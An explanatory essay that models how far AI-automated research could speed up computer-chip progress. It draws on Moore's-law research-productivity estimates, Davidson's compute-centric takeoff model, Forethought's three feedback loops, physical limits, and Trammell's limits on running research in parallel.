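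Machine time is already expensive. TSMC said it planned to spend $52–56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. Better scheduling and maintenance can increase that equipment's output, but a lithography machine that already runs 80% of the time could print at most 25% more wafers unless it also became faster.

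## How far automated research could speed up hardware progress

AI can permanently speed up chip improvement only if the amount of useful research keeps growing faster than it used to. A one-time increase in research, however large, speeds up progress only temporarily, because chips get harder to improve as they get better. Economists have a simple model of this process, and rough estimates of its parameters come from the history of Moore's law.

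### Research effort and Moore's law

The model relates the growth rate of chip performance, A, to research effort, S:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here α is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.4, doubling them makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for the same equipment. β measures how much harder progress becomes as chips improve.

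For growth to stay steady, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. This gives

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of S

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) applies this framework to Moore's law. Transistor counts had doubled about every two years, or 35% a year with continuous compounding, but maintaining that rate came to require more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. The working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that effort grew 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014. At λ = 1, β is therefore 6.8 / 35, or about 0.2.

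They measured effort by adding up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing it by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For conglomerates such as IBM, they counted only part of the spending, based on the share of patents that concerned semiconductors. Other ways of adding up the spending gave increases of between 8-fold and 26-fold, which would put β between 0.14 and 0.22. Intel's effort rose 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

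A β of 0.2 is low compared with the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the US economy as a whole. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies kept increasing their research, not because chips are unusually hard to improve.

The trend still depends on that increase. If effort had stopped growing, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about 3.4 years within a decade. If chip companies' research budgets level off, AI will have to replace the missing growth before it can speed up the trend.

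### What the estimate leaves open

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the expectation that constant effort should produce constant exponential growth. By an earlier draft's figures, chips had become 32 million times as dense since 1970, and the next doubling, to 64 million, is a far larger step than the first. This is a good reason not to be surprised by the result, but it does not affect the estimate of β, which a forecaster still needs to work out how much effort the next doubling takes.

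A more serious problem is that transistor density does not measure price. According to the magazine Asterisk, cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, although density kept rising. Buyers therefore got less from the later research than the density figures suggest. But FLOP per dollar kept improving as designers made better use of transistors, and an estimate based directly on FLOP per dollar, described below, gives a similar ratio of progress to effort.

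Chip companies also benefited from research that the spending figures leave out, for example in materials science. Bloom and colleagues note that such help would not account for the fall in research productivity. But if outside research produced part of the 35%, the measured effort produced only the rest, and adding AI researchers to chip companies would achieve less than the model predicts.

Finally, we can estimate only the ratio λ / β from a steady trend, and it is about 5. Both λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.4 with β = 0.08 fit the same history, but they differ greatly in how soon extra research would improve hardware.

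### A tenfold rise in effort

Suppose AI raises effective research effort tenfold, after which effort grows at its old rate. Progress immediately becomes 10^λ times as fast, then slows as the chips get better. It returns to its old rate once A^β is 10^λ times as high as it would otherwise have been, so the eventual gain in performance is

10^(λ / β)

At λ = 1 and β = 0.2, this is a factor of 100,000. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, it is only 100. But the second pair of values implies a historical growth rate of 14% a year instead of 35%, so it can be right only if most past progress came from something other than the measured effort.

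The eventual gain can take decades to arrive. After t years, with effort growing at 7% a year, it is

gain = [10^λ − (10^λ − 1) × e^(−0.07λt)]^(1/β)

| λ | β | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 650× | 5,200× | 29,000× | 100,000× |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 9× | 51× | 520× | 100,000× |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5× | 4.8× | 12× | 100× |

*Chip performance relative to the level it would have reached without the extra effort, ignoring physical limits.*

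The gain is one-off, but over ten years it would look like a faster rate of progress. In the second row, progress after a decade is still 1.8 times as fast as before.

Even if AI tools added only 10% to effective effort, chips would be 7% to 16% better after five years, or 0.1 to 0.2 of a doubling, using the values in the first two rows.

A lasting change requires effort to grow faster. If it grew 14% a year instead of 7%, the doubling time in the model would eventually fall from two years to one and stay there as long as effort kept growing at that rate.

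### Experiments that AI cannot hurry

Chip research needs test wafers, machines and factory time as well as researchers, so ten times as many AI researchers would not mean ten times as much research effort. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

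The last of these matters most when AI labour is abundant. Suppose thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, and experiments and equipment the other 40%. If researchers can partly make up for fewer experiments by planning and simulating more, a common formula is

effort = labour^0.6 × experiments^0.4

With the same number of experiments, ten times the labour gives 10^0.6, or 4 times, the effort. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, and waiting for them takes up 40% of a project's time, the speed-up from k times as much labour is at most

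speed-up = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / k)

| Increase in AI labour | Effort if thinking can partly replace experiments | Effort if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4× | 2.2× |
| 100× | 16× | 2.5× |
| 1,000,000× | 4,000× | 2.5× |

The two formulas give fairly similar results if labour increases tenfold, but they differ by a factor of more than a thousand if it increases a millionfold. No historical data cover an increase that large. The true result for chips is probably between the two, since simulators can replace some wafer tests but not the final ones.

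Even the pessimistic formula allows a large gain. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, a lasting 2.5-fold rise in effort makes chips about 17 times as good after ten years and eventually about 100 times as good. But under this formula, AI labour alone cannot keep effort growing, so the faster rate of progress would not last.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Unlike human labour, AI labour can grow as chips improve. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, was an early attempt to quantify this feedback. It measures progress in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If software improves tenfold, one FLOP counts as ten. The model simulates software research, hardware research and spending on training runs together. In the simulation, as AI becomes able to do more tasks, it speeds up both kinds of research and attracts more investment,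 which produces better AI.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means companies could profitably make the switch within a year. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from 20% of tasks to 100%, with an 80% interval from under one year to more than 12.

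In the model presented in Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the median doubling time of FLOP per dollar falls from 3.1 years a decade before full automation to 0.3 years one year before it. Epoch AI has since measured a doubling time of 1.7 years, so the model's starting value was too slow.

The final value, a doubling in under four months, is hard to reconcile with the time it takes to make chips. Rubin took ten months after tape-out, and overlapping generations could bring new chips out less than ten months apart. But AI researchers cannot run on a new chip until it is made, so better chips cannot lead to more research faster than factories can produce them. Davidson's model does account for limits on Moore's law and the time needed to build factories, both of which slow progress. It is more optimistic about people, because it assumes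 that those whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks at once.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill separate the feedback into three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They call many of their numbers very rough.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone | Room for improvement |
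|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, foundries and equipment makers | Updating factories and making the new chips (many months) | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 10⁵ |

*Room for improvement is the factor by which each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits. The production figure assumes energy captured on Earth.*

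The loops would probably start in the order shown. AI companies have direct access to their own researchers' work and can generate their own training data. Chip research involves more varied tasks, physical experiments and knowledge that experienced engineers pass on in person. Chip production also needs capable robots.

A loop accelerates if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The companion note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research inputs double. If r is above 1, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. The AI systems running on that output then add to the inputs faster than before, so growth speeds up. In the model above, r is λ / β.

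Their estimate of r for chip technology takes several steps:

1. Past data on FLOP per dollar suggest about 5 for all research inputs, the same ratio as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply.
2. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, r is about 3 for thinking alone.
3. Better hardware also lets developers train more capable models, not just run more copies, which roughly doubles r to 6.
4. The easiest improvements come first, so r falls over time, perhaps to 4.

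The second step is the most important for chips. It uses the formula in which thinking can partly replace experiments. If AI runs into a fixed limit on the number of useful experiments, r eventually falls to zero, however high it was before. The last step is a guess. Davidson and colleagues also reduce their estimate by an unspecified amount to account for experts who think today's technology is nearing its limits. Their 65% is therefore a judgement that r will probably stay above 1, excluding regulation, conflict and other human causes of delay.

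One estimate puts the chance that progress accelerates at 75% if the software and chip technology feedback loops work together, and at 90% with all three loops. Even a brief burst of software progress could help chip development by producing automated researchers good enough to shorten the hardware delays. In the fastest scenario, this happens before software progress slows noticeably. In the slowest, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress, which speeds up only as robots expand the whole industry.

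### Physical limits

Chip technology has two limits in the Forethought estimates. Today's kind of chip could improve about 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings. A change of technology could bring the total to about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, as chips approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use to erase one bit:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reversible computing avoids erasing bits, so it could in theory use even less.

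These limits apply to operations per joule. The price of compute could fall further, because manufacturing could also get cheaper. Electricity is about 7% of the annual cost of a data centre, so if everything else were free, FLOP per dollar would rise about 14-fold. If chips were also 100 times as efficient, it would rise about 1,400-fold, or ten and a half doublings. Reaching GATE's ceiling of a 100,000-fold rise would therefore require cheaper electricity or a much larger gain in efficiency.

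The limits on shrinking transistors are closer. A 2023 article in Asterisk cited an estimate that the smallest practical transistor gate is 4 to 5 nanometres long, because heat would switch anything smaller on and off at random. The article forecast that the industry would reach that size by 2030, and cited a prediction that lithography would reach its limits around 2029. Chips could still improve without smaller transistors. The article put the gain from stacking transistors at 10-fold or more by 2030, and the gain from more specialised chips at up to 10-fold. Replacing transistors with optical or other devices might give a 5-fold to 1,000-fold gain, if it works at all.

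Progress can also be uneven. According to Asterisk, the speed at which chips exchange data with ordinary memory rose 30-fold in 20 years, while their arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold. Improving only the arithmetic would leave memory as the bottleneck.

### How soon chips could improve 100-fold

At the current doubling time of 1.7 years, a 100-fold improvement takes about 11 years. To see what feedback could change, suppose AI takes over the thinking in chip research, the number of AI researchers then rises in proportion to chip performance, and the number of experiments stays the same. Effort is then proportional to A^0.6, so

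growth of A ∝ A^(0.6λ − β)

At λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.4. Each doubling of performance speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3, so the first doubling takes 1.7 years, the second 1.3 years and the third one year.

| Assumption | λ = 1, β = 0.2 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| AI labour grows with chip performance | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| The same, but no doubling takes less than a year | 7.6 | 8.5 |
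| AI labour first jumps tenfold, then grows with chip performance | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| The same, but no doubling takes less than a year | 6.6 | 6.6 |

*Years for a 100-fold improvement in chip performance.*

If each doubling takes at least a year, the 100-fold improvement would take more than six years, even with a tenfold jump in AI labour. The one-year minimum is a guess, but a reasonable one for the early years, because Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist takes about 12 months. The minimum could be shorter if a very good design team fits more than one doubling into a generation, or if AI speeds up factories.

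The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that the time it takes to go around a loop plays a central role in feedback loops in general. He also argues that recent models drawn from economics make it look too easy to reach a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, progress would accelerate this way if each chip generation took a year but brought a larger improvement than the one before.

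### Can enough researchers work at once?

The newest of these models predicts faster growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) link several sectors so that progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

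That result concerns AI and the economy, with little automation outside software, so it is weak evidence that using AI to do chip research would speed up that research much. It does suggest that chips could improve without a feedback loop of their own, since faster software progress could bring chip research both money and better tools.

Two months later, Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, challenged the assumption in standard models of this kind that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Trammell thinks this cannot be right, because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

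Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools raise it. An accurate simulator of a production line, for example, lets many teams test ideas at the same time. The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard results hold.
- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, growth still becomes explosive, but later.
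- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Even the last case could be a lasting change in the rate of progress, so Trammell's argument is much stronger against a singularity than against a shorter doubling time.

AI researchers may also be able to achieve more than human researchers. They can start with the same knowledge, share results instantly and skip years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large one-time jump. AI researchers could also get better at choosing experiments, so that they learn more from each test wafer. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and a hundred copies may add little to the first one's ideas.

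Trammell's main examples come from AI research, where an experiment is a computer program. The maximum speedup is probably lower in chip manufacturing, where each experiment uses wafers and machine time that could have gone to making chips for sale. It should be highest in circuit design, because agents can simulate many versions of a circuit at once and send only the best one to the foundry.
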